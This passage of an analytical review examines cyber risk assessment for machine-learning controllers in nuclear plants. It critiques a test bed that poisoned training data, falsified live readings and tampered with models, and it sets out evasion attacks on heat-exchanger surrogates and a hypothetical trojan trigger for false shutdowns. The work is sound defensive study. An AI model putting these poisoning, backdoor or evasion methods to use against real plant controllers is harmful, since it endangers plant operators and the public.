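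MITRE, a US non-profit organisation, maintains ATT&CK for Industrial Control Systems, a catalogue of techniques that attackers have used against these systems. It groups the techniques by purpose, such as impairing control of the process or stopping safety functions from responding. Defenders can check whether they would notice each technique. Because the catalogue draws mainly on past behaviour, it is a better guide to attacks that have worked before than to new kinds.

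ATLAS, another MITRE catalogue, serves the same purpose for AI systems. It includes researchers' demonstrations as well as real incidents, so it covers techniques that nobody has yet used against a plant. An analyst can use it as a reminder to consider poisoned training data or a copied model, but it contains little about valves and pumps.

The four privacy attacks described earlier come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, which sorts attacks by the stage of learning at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The taxonomy is useful here mainly because it describes threats precisely. For example, an attacker who knows a model's parameters can calculate a misleading input directly, while one who sees only the outputs has to experiment, which takes more attempts and gives defenders more chances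 to notice. Spirito and colleagues use a looser scheme, taken from a web article, that sorts attacks by stage and by whether the aim is espionage, sabotage or fraud. They also treat trojans and backdoors as separate attacks.

If attackers produce a false water level for a steam generator, an analyst can use the kill chain to work out how far they must have got, and ATT&CK to identify what else they may have done, such as suppressing alarms. ATLAS and the taxonomy help the analyst establish whether the attackers exploited a weakness in the model or simply gave it false numbers. After using all four, the analyst still doesn't know whether the steam generator would run dry.

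### Starting from the damage

Other methods begin with the steam generator and work backwards. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats an accident as a failure of control. Analysts decide which losses they want to prevent, draw the loops that control the plant, and look for control actions that would be unsafe. There are four types, and the feedwater valve can illustrate all of them:

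- The controller takes an action that causes a hazard: it opens the valve when the level is already high.
- It fails to take a necessary action: it leaves the valve closed while the level falls.
- It acts too early, too late or in the wrong order: it adds water only after the level has dropped too far.
- It stops too soon or continues too long: it keeps adding water after the level has recovered.

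The analysts then ask what could cause each unsafe action. For a learned controller, the causes include a worn sensor, poor training data and a backdoor. This approach suits learned components because the unsafe actions stay the same whatever has gone wrong inside the model. But it depends heavily on people who know how a plant behaves. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL, 2026) consulted a retired operator from the Diablo Canyon plant for its cybersecurity scenarios.

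Sandia National Laboratories and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an industry research body, have combined STPA with traditional probabilistic risk assessment. Sandia's *Nuclear Energy Cybersecurity by Design* calls the combined method HAZCADS (Hazard and Consequence Analysis for Digital Systems).

Combinations of actions are difficult to examine by hand. Hahn (2026), in *Analytic Solutions to Determining Cyber Threat Risk*, considers 100 possible actions taken five at a time:

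C(100, 5) = 100! / (95! × 5!) = 75,287,520

If each simulation took one minute, a single computer would need about 143 years, without counting different orders of the same actions separately. Five actions can occur in 120 different orders, which brings the total to about nine billion simulations, even without varying the timing.

Hahn's program, ARCADE, uses a plant simulator to search selectively for unsafe actions. It starts with single actions during steady operation, sweeping each control across its physical range and measuring how far and how fast the plant departs from its best state. It then examines the actions that cause large disturbances more closely, searching omissions, timing and combinations that might reinforce one another. ARCADE can already search for the first of the four types of unsafe action, but the timing searches have not yet been added.

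Hahn tried the analysis on Asherah, a simulated pressurised water reactor from the University of São Paulo, and found that an attacker could do harm by opening a pressure-relief valve. Hahn then added a rupture disc in line with the valve. The disc is a thin barrier that bursts only under real overpressure, and it has no software to attack. In the simulation, a malicious command to open the valve no longer caused harm, and the plant could still release excess pressure. Hahn concedes that the disc may not meet a real plant's operating needs, and Asherah is not a qualified plant simulator.

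Two actions that each barely disturb the plant could be harmful together, but the selective search might never try that combination because it follows up only large disturbances. Hahn lists proving that the search is complete as future work.

Consequence-driven cyber-informed engineering, another method from Idaho National Laboratory, applies the same reasoning to a whole organisation. Managers choose the few events the organisation could not tolerate, and engineers map the systems and suppliers involved. Analysts then work out how a capable attacker could cause those events, and the engineers try to make them impossible, preferably through a physical limit such as the rupture disc. The team assumes from the start that a determined attacker will get in, so it spends less time debating firewalls. However, any event the managers leave out at the beginning gets no attention later.

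### The tiered analysis for advanced reactors

US regulators have adopted a consequence-led approach for plants licensed under a new framework. NRC's *Establishing Cybersecurity Programs for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026) describes it as one acceptable method. The analysis covers two consequences: a radioactive release that exceeds the dose limits for design-basis accidents, and the loss of digital functions needed for physical security.

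Analysts work through up to three tiers. At the facility level, they ask whether the plant's design and physical protection would prevent both consequences even if an attack succeeded. If so, they can stop. Otherwise they move to the function level and look at how an attacker could gain access. They try to remove that access with passive measures, such as a ban on wireless connections or a device that lets data through in only one direction. At the system level, they write out any remaining attack scenarios in detail and choose active defences such as detection and response.

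Suppose an attacker could make the fictional twin issue any command. If passive cooling and an independent protection system kept the release below the limits whatever the command, the analysis of the release could end at the facility level, and analysts would not have to determine whether the attacker used poisoning, a backdoor or an evasion attack. This is a considerable advantage, because nobody can list all the ways a large learned model might fail.

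An analogue system with no software is still vulnerable to cyber-attack if it depends on digital tools. The NRC gives the example of a digital calibration tool that is corrupted in its supply chain and disables an analogue system by setting it incorrectly. The NRC also wants the systems involved in accident scenarios to be protected during development, simulation and maintenance. For a machine-learning component, this would reasonably include protecting the training data.

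The NRC generally does not count an attack as having an adverse impact if it makes a safety system actuate properly and no radiological sabotage follows. The false shutdown in Idaho National Laboratory's example could therefore drop out of the analysis at the first tier, even though the attacker wanted to stop the plant. An owner who cares about lost electricity has to add it as a separate consequence.

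### Probabilities and games

Sandia National Laboratories (2021) suggests combining quantitative and qualitative assessment, and calls for a single framework for safety, physical security and cybersecurity. *On the Recent Research Advancements of Cyber Security of Nuclear Power Plants* (Li and Liu, 2018) reviews some of the models that could be used for the quantitative part.

Researchers can seldom attack a running plant to collect data. Shin and colleagues therefore used a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities that analysts update as evidence arrives. They later joined it to an event tree, which follows an attack through a series of successes and failures. In a simple invented case, an attacker has a 10% chance of falsifying the level reading, the detector misses 20% of false readings, and the remaining safeguards fail 5% of the time. The chance of harm is:

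0.10 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.001

The 20% miss rate comes from tests on a particular set of false readings. If the attacker can choose a reading that the same detector always misses, that factor becomes 1 and the chance of harm rises fivefold, to 0.005. An event tree can represent this if the analyst accounts for the fact that the attacker may have studied the detector.

An attack tree starts with the attacker's goal and divides it into smaller goals until each is concrete enough to assess. Li and Liu consider attack trees easy to understand and suitable for calculation. They mention game theory only as a possible next step. In a game-theoretic model, the attacker's behaviour depends on the defence, so the frequency of attack is a result of the calculation rather than an input.

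Suppose inspectors can check either the training data or the live measurements each week. An attack on unchecked training data causes a loss of 10 units, an attack on unchecked measurements causes a loss of 5, and an attack on whatever the inspectors check causes no loss. If they check the training data with probability q, the expected loss is 10(1 − q) from an attack on the training data and 5q from an attack on the measurements. The inspectors do best by making these equal, which gives q = 2/3. By the same reasoning, the attacker does best by attacking the training data with probability 1/3 and the measurements with probability 2/3.

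Most attacks target the live measurements, even though the training data is more valuable, because inspectors guard the training data more closely. An analyst who saw only the incident log might move the inspectors to the live measurements, leaving the training data open to an attack that would do twice as much damage.

*Finite-Horizon Semi-Markov Game for Time-Sensitive Attack Response and Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Nuclear Power Plants* (Zhao, Huang, Smidts and colleagues, 2020) applies a much more elaborate game to a digital feedwater control system. The players are the plant operator and an attacker inside the plant, and the solution specifies how the operator should respond as time passes and the state of the system changes. Such a model can be only as accurate as its assumptions about what the attacker wants. Li and Liu cite an analysis of Stuxnet by Slayton, who found that the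 attack very likely cost the attackers much more than it cost the defenders. But both sides probably saw benefits about a hundred times greater than their costs, so higher costs alone might not have deterred the attackers.

### What a three-level matrix hides

Many assessments use a matrix instead of such calculations, rating each attack's likelihood and impact as low, medium or high. *Cyber Risk Assessment of Traditional and Automated Machine Learning* (Yockey, 2023) used one to rank attacks after a test-bed experiment. It based likelihood on an attack's complexity and the insider knowledge required, and impact on the change in the model's accuracy.

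Analysts often score such a grid by giving the levels the values 1, 2 and 3 and multiplying likelihood by impact. The four invented attacks below show what the grid can hide. In this example, medium likelihood is 1% to 10% per year and medium impact is $1 million to $100 million.

| Attack | Chance per year | Loss | Likelihood × impact | Score | Average loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9% | $90 million | 2 × 2 | 4 | $8.1 million |
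| B | 12% | $2 million | 3 × 2 | 6 | $240,000 |
| C | 0.9% | $5 billion | 1 × 3 | 3 | $45 million |
| D | 0.01% | $120 million | 1 × 3 | 3 | $12,000 |

Attack B has the highest score, although A's average loss is about 34 times B's. C shares the lowest score with D but has by far the largest average loss of the four, 3,750 times that of D. The levels show only order, so multiplying them has no clear meaning. Numbering the impact levels 1, 3 and 10 would be just as valid, and would give C and D a score of 10, B a score of 9 and A a score of 6. The ranking would change without any new information about the attacks.

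Louis Anthony Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) proved that a risk matrix can give the higher rating to the smaller risk. When frequent events tend to be mild and rare ones severe, a matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. Attacks on nuclear plants may well follow that pattern.

A separate problem with Yockey's scale of impact is that a large drop in accuracy may be harmless in a model that only advises an operator, while a small drop could matter a great deal in a model that moves a valve. The matrix is still useful for deciding which attacks a design team should discuss first, but not for dividing up a budget.

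### Can an intelligent adversary have a frequency?

Critics of cyber risk scores argue that any attack frequency an analyst assigns is a guess. Engineers can estimate how often a pump fails from the records of similar pumps, and installing a better valve elsewhere does not change that rate. Attackers, however, adapt to new defences by waiting, switching targets and sharing what they have learned, so a rate based on past attacks may no longer hold. There are also no known attacks on machine-learning components at nuclear plants from which to estimate a rate.

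Analysts who rank by consequence reply that they don't need to know how often attacks occur. In the usual formula, risk is the chance of an attack times the chance that it succeeds times the loss. The NRC's tiered method assumes that an attack succeeds as soon as the adversary has access, so analysts can concentrate on access and loss. A physical limit such as the rupture disc then has the same value however often attackers try.

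I find this reply convincing for the worst accidents, where a designer can sometimes remove the possibility altogether.

It is weaker for lost electricity, because no design can rule out every false shutdown and the owner has to decide how much prevention is worth paying for.

Consequence-led methods also end up relying on likelihood. The NRC's definition of risk analysis includes how likely an event is. The underlying regulation, eCFR's *Technology-inclusive requirements for protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks*, requires protection only up to the design-basis threat, the official description of the attackers that a plant must withstand. Whoever writes that description has to judge which attackers are plausible.

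Reuters Events' *Nuclear cyber security research sharpens digital upgrade valuations* describes a compromise EPRI has tried, which compares the difficulty of an attack with the probability that equipment would fail with serious consequences. Engineers can examine difficulty without guessing at anyone's intentions. But an easy attack may never happen if nobody wants to carry it out. Attacks also become easier as tools improve, so the ratings need regular revision.

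A security budget implies an estimate of how often attacks would succeed, even when nobody states one. If an owner spends $1 million a year on a measure that would fully prevent a $100 million loss, the spending is worthwhile on average only if the attack would otherwise have at least a 1% chance of succeeding each year. If an analyst can only place that chance between 0.1% and 5%, the owner still cannot tell whether the measure is worth buying, but can see that the decision depends on a number nobody knows.

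## A test-bed attack on an autonomous control system

Researchers from the Georgia Institute of Technology and Idaho National Laboratory built an autonomous control system, connected it to a simulated reactor and attacked it. Yockey, Erickson and Spirito (2023) published the work as *Cyber threat assessment of machine learning driven autonomous control systems of nuclear power plants*. They built one version by hand and another with software that tunes models automatically, and concluded that neither was inherently more secure.

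Most of the measurements appear in the laboratory report by Spirito and Lamb, which draws on the thesis Patience Lamb wrote under the name Patience Yockey. The article, thesis and report describe one project, so they do not independently confirm each other.

### The test bed

The test bed has five parts. One computer runs a simulator of an entire pressurised water reactor, including its digital controls. A real industrial controller receives the simulated measurements and passes them to the autonomous control system, which runs on another machine. The other two parts are a database of training records and a computer for the attacker. Although the physics is simulated, the controller is real, so measurements travel between machines much as they would in a plant, and the attacker can alter them on the way.

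Spirito and Lamb chose a conventional reactor because they found no simulation of an advanced reactor with detailed enough controls. Yockey's thesis also used a simpler, entirely virtual test bed built on Asherah, the simulated reactor in which Hahn studied a pressure-relief valve.

The control system reads 70 variables every 50 milliseconds and evaluates the plant's behavior in 100-second windows, so each window contains 2,000 readings of every variable. For training, the researchers recorded seven hours of simulated operation at the beginning of the core's life. In each hour, the reactor ran at full power for 30 minutes, at 70% for 15 minutes and at full power again for 15 minutes.

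The researchers then spliced in a fault in which they moved the feedwater valve of one steam generator from its usual 50% open to 30% open for 32 seconds. Abnormal data make up about seven minutes (1.712%) of the combined record, so they presumably include the plant's response as well as the valve movement.

In the hand-tuned version, the researchers chose each model's type and settings themselves. In the other, they used *AutoML*, software that tries many models and settings and keeps the best. Both versions contain three of the four digital twins described earlier: a fault detector, a classifier and a forecaster. Spirito and Lamb left out the fourth, the strategy selector, because they thought the control actions follow directly from the other models' outputs.

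### The fault detector and its threshold

The hand-tuned fault detector is an autoencoder, which the researchers preferred to two other methods for its precision and accuracy. It compresses the 70 variables into a layer of eight neurons and then reconstructs all 70, which is possible only because the variables depend on one another.

If O_i is the original value of variable i and R_i is the rebuilt value, the detector's error at one moment is:

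e = (1/70) × Σ (R_i − O_i)²

Over the training data, this error averaged 2.208 × 10⁻⁵. The researchers used the errors and their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they vary, to set the alarm threshold T at 5.611 × 10⁻⁴, about 25 times the average error. They calculated a malfunction score, the share of moments at which e exceeded T. The detector marked 1.744% of the training data as abnormal, close to the true 1.712%.

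The match is encouraging but incomplete evidence. A detector could mark the right number of moments and still mark some of the wrong ones.

Averaging over 70 variables also makes a single wrong value harder to notice. Suppose the detector rebuilds 69 variables perfectly and misses the last by d. The error is then d²/70, and the alarm sounds only when:

d > √(70 × 0.0005611) ≈ 0.20

If the variables are scaled from 0 to 1, as is common, one rebuilt value could be off by a fifth of its range without triggering an alarm. In practice, the alarm would probably sound at a smaller error, because one bad input also affects how the network rebuilds the other 69 values. Averaging over 100 seconds similarly makes brief faults harder to detect. A five-second disturbance would need an error nearly 20 times the threshold to push the window's average over it.

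For the AutoML detector, the software tried seven types of model and kept the one that marked closest to 1.712% of moments as abnormal. The chosen model marked 1.718%. A real plant could seldom choose a detector this way, because nobody would know exactly how much of its operating history was abnormal.

Before the attacks, both detectors distinguished several simulated faults from normal steady and changing operation.

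### The classifier and the forecaster

The classifier has to tell steady operation from a transient because falling feedwater flow is normal when power is falling but suspicious when power is constant. On live data, the hand-tuned classifier was right 99.28% of the time in steady operation and 98.56% of the time in a transient. The AutoML classifier scored 99.98% and 98.32%.

The AutoML classifier also scored 100% on its training data, but this is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. The classifier labels a reading by finding the most similar training records, so when it is tested on a training record, the closest match may be that same record.

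The forecaster predicts the steam generator's measurements, including the total flow. Both versions use recurrent neural networks, which process readings in order and carry information forward from earlier ones. AutoML's search across three kinds of recurrent network took 20 hours on the same processor that trained the hand-tuned model in 15 minutes.

The longer search produced a much more accurate model. In a transient, the AutoML forecaster's mean absolute error (the average size of the gap between predicted and true values) was 0.0138. The hand-tuned forecaster's error was 0.1992, about fourteen times as large.

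However, these figures describe a narrow task. The hand-tuned model works in intervals of 250 milliseconds, or five readings. Over such a short interval, simply repeating the latest reading would often give a nearly correct forecast. A low error therefore does not show that either model could predict a falling water level or a pump failure early enough to help.

### How 18 attacks come from three

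The researchers used three kinds of attack: data poisoning, false data injection and model tampering. They applied each kind to three models in two versions of the control system, and Spirito and Lamb count the combinations:

3 kinds of attack × 3 models × 2 versions = 18

One change to the training database affects every model trained on it, so a single act of poisoning accounts for three of the 18 in each version. The total shows how widely the researchers looked for effects, not how many separate ways they found to attack a plant.

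### Poisoned training data

For the poisoning attack, the researchers replaced the changing values of one variable in the training database, the feedwater flow into one steam generator, with a constant, the highest value in the data. The control system then restarted and retrained on the altered records. Spirito and Lamb call this a trojan, but it is ordinary data poisoning because the model's error does not depend on a hidden trigger. They also compare the false records to a large loss-of-coolant accident, which is odd because such an accident is a break in the reactor's cooling circuit and feedwater flows in a separate one.

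The forecaster reacted far more than the other two models. This table shows its mean absolute error:

| Data | Hand-tuned, before | Hand-tuned, after | AutoML, before | AutoML, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 0.0600 | about 0.141 | 0.0116 | 0.0974 |
| Live, steady operation | 0.2023 | below 3.2476 | 0.0166 | 3.2476 |
| Live, transient | 0.1992 | 5.0167 | 0.0138 | 7.1770 |

Spirito and Lamb do not report the hand-tuned model's training error after the attack, but it can be calculated from the gap they give between the hand-tuned and AutoML versions. For steady operation, they say only that the AutoML version had the higher error.

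In a transient, the attack increased the hand-tuned forecaster's error about 25-fold and the AutoML forecaster's about 520-fold. The second ratio is larger partly because the AutoML model's error was very small before the attack. After the attack, its error was only about 1.4 times the hand-tuned model's, and neither forecast would have been much use.

These errors are evidently not in kilograms per second, because an AutoML error of 7.1770 corresponded to an overprediction of 210 kilograms per second in the steam generator's total flow. For comparison, one steam generator in a large pressurised water reactor typically passes about 500 kilograms per second at full power.

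After poisoning, the AutoML error was only 0.0974 on the training data but about 74 times higher in the live transient. The forecaster had learned from the training records that feedwater flow never changes. It fitted those records reasonably well but failed in a real plant, where the flow does change. An engineer who checked the retrained model only against the altered database would have seen a modest loss of accuracy and might have blamed the retraining. Testing the model on a copy of the old records that the attacker could not reach would probably have exposed the problem before the model went back into service.

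The two versions also failed in opposite directions. The hand-tuned forecaster predicted too little flow, so a control system acting on its forecast would add feedwater and could overfill the steam generator or cause a reactor trip. The AutoML forecaster predicted too much flow. According to the conference slides *Our models matter* (Yockey, 2023), the expected response is to close the feedwater valve completely, which could dry out the steam generator or cause a trip. An attacker who poisoned the data to dry out the steam generator would therefore have tended to overfill it if the plant used the hand-tuned version. Without a copy of the control system to rehearse on, the attacker might not know which outcome to expect.

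### Why the silence of the other models mattered

The poisoning barely affected the fault detector and the classifier. If the detector had raised an alarm, the control system could have discounted the forecast, switched to a simpler controller or called a person. Instead, the plant appeared healthy while the forecaster predicted that it would soon have far too little or far too much flow. Spirito and Lamb worry that the control system would then correct a problem that did not exist.

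Part of the reason may be that the attack changed only one of the detector's 70 variables. The detector had also retrained on the false records, so it no longer had an uncorrupted baseline for normal operation to compare with the live plant. The three models learn from the same database, so they are not independent checks on one another. Anyone who corrupts that database can weaken all three, even if only one visibly fails.

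It is less certain that a silent detector would have let the bad forecast through. Spirito and Lamb describe a sequence in which the detector finds a fault, the classifier examines the component, and then the forecaster runs. If a finished system used the forecaster only after an alarm, the bad forecast would do no harm while the detector stayed silent, but the harm could begin immediately in a system that constantly used forecasts to adjust the valve. This would depend on the strategy selector, which the test bed lacked. The researchers therefore did not observe a control system causing the overfilling or drying out, but they expect both to follow from the forecasts.

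### False live measurements

The attack on live data changed a reading on its way from the controller to the control system. While the simulated reactor ran steadily at full power, the researchers changed the feedwater valve's reported position from the true value of 50% open to 30% open.

In Yockey's slides, the fault detector's error rises about 2,000-fold, from 4.071 × 10⁻⁵ to 0.08385. The higher figure is about 150 times the hand-tuned detector's alarm threshold, so less than a second of such readings would push the average for a 100-second window over the threshold. The figures must come from the hand-tuned version, because the AutoML detector's error on steady data was thousands of times smaller.

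One false value raised the detector's reconstruction error by more than 20% for 50 of the 70 variables. Each neuron in the eight-neuron layer helps to reconstruct many variables, so one false input also changes the reconstruction of correct readings. An operator would know that something was wrong but could struggle to find the false reading among the 50.

The detector worked as designed, reporting a fault when it received data that resembled a real valve malfunction. The attack exploited this behaviour, which could lead the control system to shut the reactor down unnecessarily. The test bed had no strategy selector, so the last step from alarm to shutdown again appears to be an inference.

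The false reading was also easy for the detector to recognise because it moved the valve from 50% to 30% open, exactly the fault in the training data. The result is little evidence of how the detector would perform against an attacker who hides a real fault by sending normal-looking readings, as the makers of Stuxnet did at Natanz.

A simple physical check might have prevented the false alarm. If the valve had closed that far, the feedwater flow should have fallen. A reported valve movement with no change in flow suggests a faulty or falsified position reading. An attacker could get past this check by falsifying the flow reading as well, but would then have to keep both readings consistent with each other and with the water level.

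### Tampering with the models

In the third kind of attack, the researchers directly changed the settings and parameters of trained models. Yockey reports the clearest published result in slides from May 2023: tampering raised the share of training data that the AutoML fault detector marked as abnormal from about 1.7% to 50%.

The researchers consider this kind of attack the least worrying. Retraining overwrites the altered parameters, and according to Yockey's conference slides, the other models can reduce the effect of an attack on one of them. The attacker also needs to know in detail how the designers built the model, cannot easily test the change, and may cause unintended effects. But Yockey notes that most machine-learning models are stored unencrypted on a local machine, so someone who already has access may be able to change them easily.

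The low rating may depend on the kind of tampering the researchers tried. Staff would quickly notice a detector that flagged half of normal operation as faulty, and would probably take it out of service. If an attacker made the detector only slightly less sensitive, staff might notice nothing until it missed a real fault. Retraining would repair that change too, but perhaps only after months. Comparing the model's stored file with a protected copy would reveal either change.

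### What would have happened to the reactor

Spirito and Lamb do not think the poisoning attack could damage the reactor by itself. They expect safety equipment, such as relief valves and injection systems, to compensate for wrong decisions by the control system. A second steam generator could also carry heat away if the first overfilled or dried out.

The accident Spirito and Lamb have in mind is *departure from nucleate boiling*. Normally, small bubbles form on a hot fuel rod and break away, carrying heat with them. If the rod becomes too hot for the water around it, a layer of steam covers and insulates it, and the fuel can overheat. They judge that an attacker would also have to attack the safety systems to cause this.

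The paper calls a shutdown followed by an investigation both the most plausible outcome and the best case. This is consistent with the design of existing plants, which separate control systems from protection systems. But it is an engineering judgement, since the experiment did not test how the safety systems would respond. An advanced reactor may also have different safety systems, or no steam generator of this kind.

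The shutdown could be long. If investigators suspected the forecaster and retrained it while the database still contained the false flow records, retraining would produce the same fault again. The staff would have to discover that the data were wrong before they could repair the model. The researchers' reassurance that retraining removes tampering therefore does not extend to poisoning.

### Two sets of risk scores

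The researchers rated each attack on the matrix of likelihood and impact described earlier, where impact was supposed to mean lost accuracy. They published two conflicting versions of the ratings.

| Attack and source | Hand-tuned | AutoML |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning by the easiest route, May 2023 slides | High likelihood, medium impact | High likelihood, high impact |
| False live data, May 2023 slides | High likelihood, high impact | High likelihood, low impact |
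| Poisoning, laboratory report | In the high-risk zone | Not in the high-risk zone |
| False live data, laboratory report | In the high-risk zone | In the high-risk zone |

In May 2023, Yockey concluded that AutoML was vulnerable to poisoning but more resilient to false live data, and that the opposite was true of the hand-tuned system. By September, the text of the laboratory report described poisoning as a high risk only for the hand-tuned version. Yet the AutoML forecaster's error had risen more than the hand-tuned one's, both in absolute terms and relative to its starting value.

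Spirito and Lamb's explanation is that the AutoML version, though sensitive to altered training data, would activate safety systems and trip the reactor before serious damage occurred. An early trip may well be less harmful than a slow drift towards an overfilled steam generator, but this explanation changes the definition of impact from lost accuracy to damage to the plant. If a trip limits the damage, the hand-tuned version should get credit for it too, because the same protection system protects the plant in both cases. Spirito and Lamb also describe an accidental trip as a possible result of poisoning the hand-tuned forecaster.

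The choice of data does not explain the score much better. On the training data, the hand-tuned forecaster still had a larger error after the attack than the AutoML forecaster, at about 0.141 compared with 0.0974. This is the only published comparison in which the hand-tuned forecaster did worse, and even here the AutoML forecaster's error had increased slightly more, by 0.086 compared with 0.081. A model's error on corrupted records is also a poor guide to its effect on a live plant.

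There may be a simpler reason, because the laboratory report contradicts itself about which matrix belongs to which version. The text describes the matrix with both poisoning and false live data in the high-risk zone as the hand-tuned system's, but the caption labels it AutoML. If the caption is right, poisoning was a high risk for AutoML, which would agree with both the measured errors and the May scores. The later explanation about early trips counts against this reading, but the ranking in the text is still weak support for choosing AutoML as a defence against poisoning.

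In the journal article, Yockey, Erickson and Spirito describe both versions as similarly resilient to all three kinds of attack, which they say proves that neither is inherently more secure. The practical case for this is that poisoning ruined both forecasters, and an attacker would care little whether the error was 5 or 7. But "proving" is too strong, because two systems placed in similar squares of a matrix may still fail at different rates.

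The experiment also cannot isolate the effect of automatic tuning, because the hand-tuned and AutoML versions used different types of model for each task. If the AutoML forecaster was more sensitive to poisoning, the cause may have been its type of network, its longer training or a closer fit to the data, including the false part. To separate these causes, researchers would have to tune the same type of model both ways and repeat the training several times.

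### The assumed insider

The attacker in this scenario is an outsider working inside the plant during an outage, with physical access to the control system's network, a wired connection and computers brought from elsewhere. The attacker also fully understands the control system's design and equipment. For the risk assessment, Spirito and Lamb assume the attacker has expertise in cybersecurity, nuclear engineering and machine learning.

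These assumptions are reasonable for the experiment, which was meant to find out what corrupted data would do. The researchers would have learned nothing about the models if security had stopped the attacker at the outset. Contractors do enter plants during outages, and an attacker could present a malicious retraining as routine maintenance to correct for drift, a model's gradual loss of accuracy as the plant changes.

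They do limit what the likelihood scores mean. The chance of a successful attack is the chance that such a person gets into position, multiplied by the chance of success from there:

P(success) = P(insider in position) × P(success | insider in position)

The scores describe the second factor, the chance that an attack succeeds once the insider is in place. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this chance is 90% but a plant has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of admitting such an insider. The chance of a successful attack is then 0.09% per year, but the matrix would still rate the attack as high likelihood. Better vetting could greatly lower the first factor, the chance of admitting the insider, without changing any attack's position on the matrix.

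### One plant and a few minutes of data

The published measurements come from one simulated reactor in one phase of its life, as it followed a regular pattern of power changes. The validation data, held back to check the models, came from the same recording, and its seven hours are nearly identical. A model that does well on such data may still fail with an older core, a worn sensor or an unusual sequence of events.

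The live tests were also short. Spirito and Lamb evaluated the models on the same two 100-second windows, one of steady operation and one in which power fell from 100% to 75%. They report one error for each condition, with no range across repeated runs. Recurrent networks start training from random parameters, so their results can vary from one training run to the next. Chance is unlikely to explain a 500-fold increase, but it could explain the smaller difference between 5.0 and 7.2.

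The experiment shows that altering one variable in a training database can ruin a forecaster's predictions while a fault detector raises no alarm, and that one false live reading can make a healthy plant look faulty. One good example is enough to show that these effects are possible. The comparison between hand tuning and AutoML and the ranking of attacks by risk would need many more examples to support them.

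### Trojans and reprogramming without an experiment

The laboratory report's title mentions inference, trojans and adversarial reprogramming, but the chapters on trojans and reprogramming describe only possible attacks and general defences, without experiments. For example, an attacker might train a model to order a shutdown whenever it detects a certain sequence of power changes. This is plausible, but the researchers did not plant such a trigger or measure whether a detector would find it. The poisoning results cannot substitute for these tests, because the poisoned forecaster was wrong in ordinary operation, when a good backdoor would stay hidden.

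The report also defines adversarial reprogramming in two ways. In one chapter, the attacker may alter the model's parameters, while another chapter uses the usual definition, in which the attacker changes only the inputs.

Its worked example fits neither. It adds small random numbers to the inputs of a model that predicts when equipment needs maintenance, which gives the model no new task. It is not even a good evasion attack. To see why, take a model that adds up 70 inputs, each multiplied by the same weight w. Random errors with a typical size of s partly cancel, so the output usually changes by about:

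√70 × w × s ≈ 8.4ws

Real sensors produce random noise all the time, and engineers expect a model to tolerate it. Errors of the same size, chosen to push the output in one direction, would change it by 70ws, more than eight times as much as random noise would. The example has no measured result, so it is not evidence that reprogramming would work on a reactor's control system.

The trojan chapter contains the phrase "the dataset you shared earlier", which suggests that a chatbot drafted some of the text. This is another reason to treat those chapters as a list of ideas. It casts less doubt on the measurements, several of which also appear in Yockey's slides, including the AutoML forecaster's errors before and after poisoning.

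## Simulated attacks on models that predict, diagnose and control

The test-bed researchers ruined a forecasting model by corrupting its training data. Other researchers have searched for measurements that already trained models handle badly. This work needs only the model and a computer, so a team can try thousands of altered inputs, but there is no plant to respond to the model's mistakes.

### Finding the worst input

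An evasion attack is an optimisation problem. For a model f, true measurements x and altered measurements x′, the attacker wants to:

maximise |f(x′) − f(x)|
subject to |x′_i − x_i| ≤ ε_i and l_i ≤ x′_i ≤ u_i for every measurement i

Here ε_i is the most that measurement i may change, and l_i and u_i are the lowest and highest values it could plausibly have. Some researchers also limit how many measurements may change. This formulation reverses Zhu's by fixing the allowed size of the change and finding the largest error.

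Suppose an invented linear model forecasts the water level in a steam generator, in per cent, from a level reading L and a feedwater flow reading F in kilograms per second. Steam leaves at a steady 500 kilograms per second:

y = L + 0.1 × (F − 500)

The true readings are L = 44 and F = 500, so the forecast is 44%. The attacker may change the level by up to 1 point and the flow by up to 20 kilograms per second, but the flow must stay between 485 and 515 to look normal. Changing only the level moves the forecast by up to 1 point. Changing only the flow moves it by up to 1.5 points, because the normal range limits the change to 15 kilograms per second. Raising both readings to their limits gives a forecast of 46.5%, an error of 2.5 points. Raising one to its limit and lowering the other to its limit gives an error of only 0.5 points, because the effects partly cancel.

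The worst input to a linear model is always at a corner of the permitted region, so an attacker can find it easily. In a neural network, the effect of one input depends on the others, so the attacker has to search for the worst input, whether or not they know the model's parameters.

The 2.5-point error does not necessarily mean the model is flawed. If the real level rises by 0.1 points for each extra kilogram per second, the forecast is right for the numbers the model received, and the attack is false data injection. If the real level rises by only 0.04 points, a perfect model's forecast would have moved by 1.6 points, and the remaining 0.9 is model error that better training could remove.

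### Surrogates of a heat exchanger

In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins*, Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026) searched for bad inputs to four *neural operators* used as surrogates of a heat exchanger. Neural operators are networks that take a description of the conditions around a system and predict a whole field, such as the pressure at every point inside it.

The heat exchanger is a single rectangular channel. Each surrogate has 102 inputs: the speed and temperature of the incoming fluid, and the heat entering through the wall at 100 points. It predicts the pressure and three components of velocity at 3,977 points, for a total of 15,908 numbers. The researchers ran 1,546 fluid simulations, trained the surrogates on 1,236 of them and kept 310 for testing. Each simulation took 45 to 90 minutes, while a surrogate makes a prediction in about two milliseconds.

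For each test case, the attack could replace 1, 3, 5 or 10 of the inputs with values within one standard deviation of the training average. An evolutionary search, which used only the surrogate's outputs, generated many candidate changes, combined the more damaging ones and repeated the process. The researchers counted an attack as successful if it changed the predicted field by more than 30%.

| Surrogate | Error without attack | Success, 1 input | Success, 3 inputs | Success, 10 inputs | Largest error under attack |
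|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOMAD | 1.28% | 8.6% | 22.6% | 62.3% | 47.7% |
| MIMONet | 1.34% | 9.4% | 13.1% | 36.1% | 38.3% |
| S-DeepONet | 1.45% | 17.1% | 94.5% | 100% | 62.8% |
| POD-DeepONet | 1.52% | 24.5% | 25.2% | 29.6% | 37.0% |

Random changes within the same limits succeeded in under 9% of cases, and usually in far fewer, so an ordinary sensor fault would seldom do this much damage. The comparison somewhat overstates the search's advantage, because the search tried thousands of candidates per case against 50 random ones.

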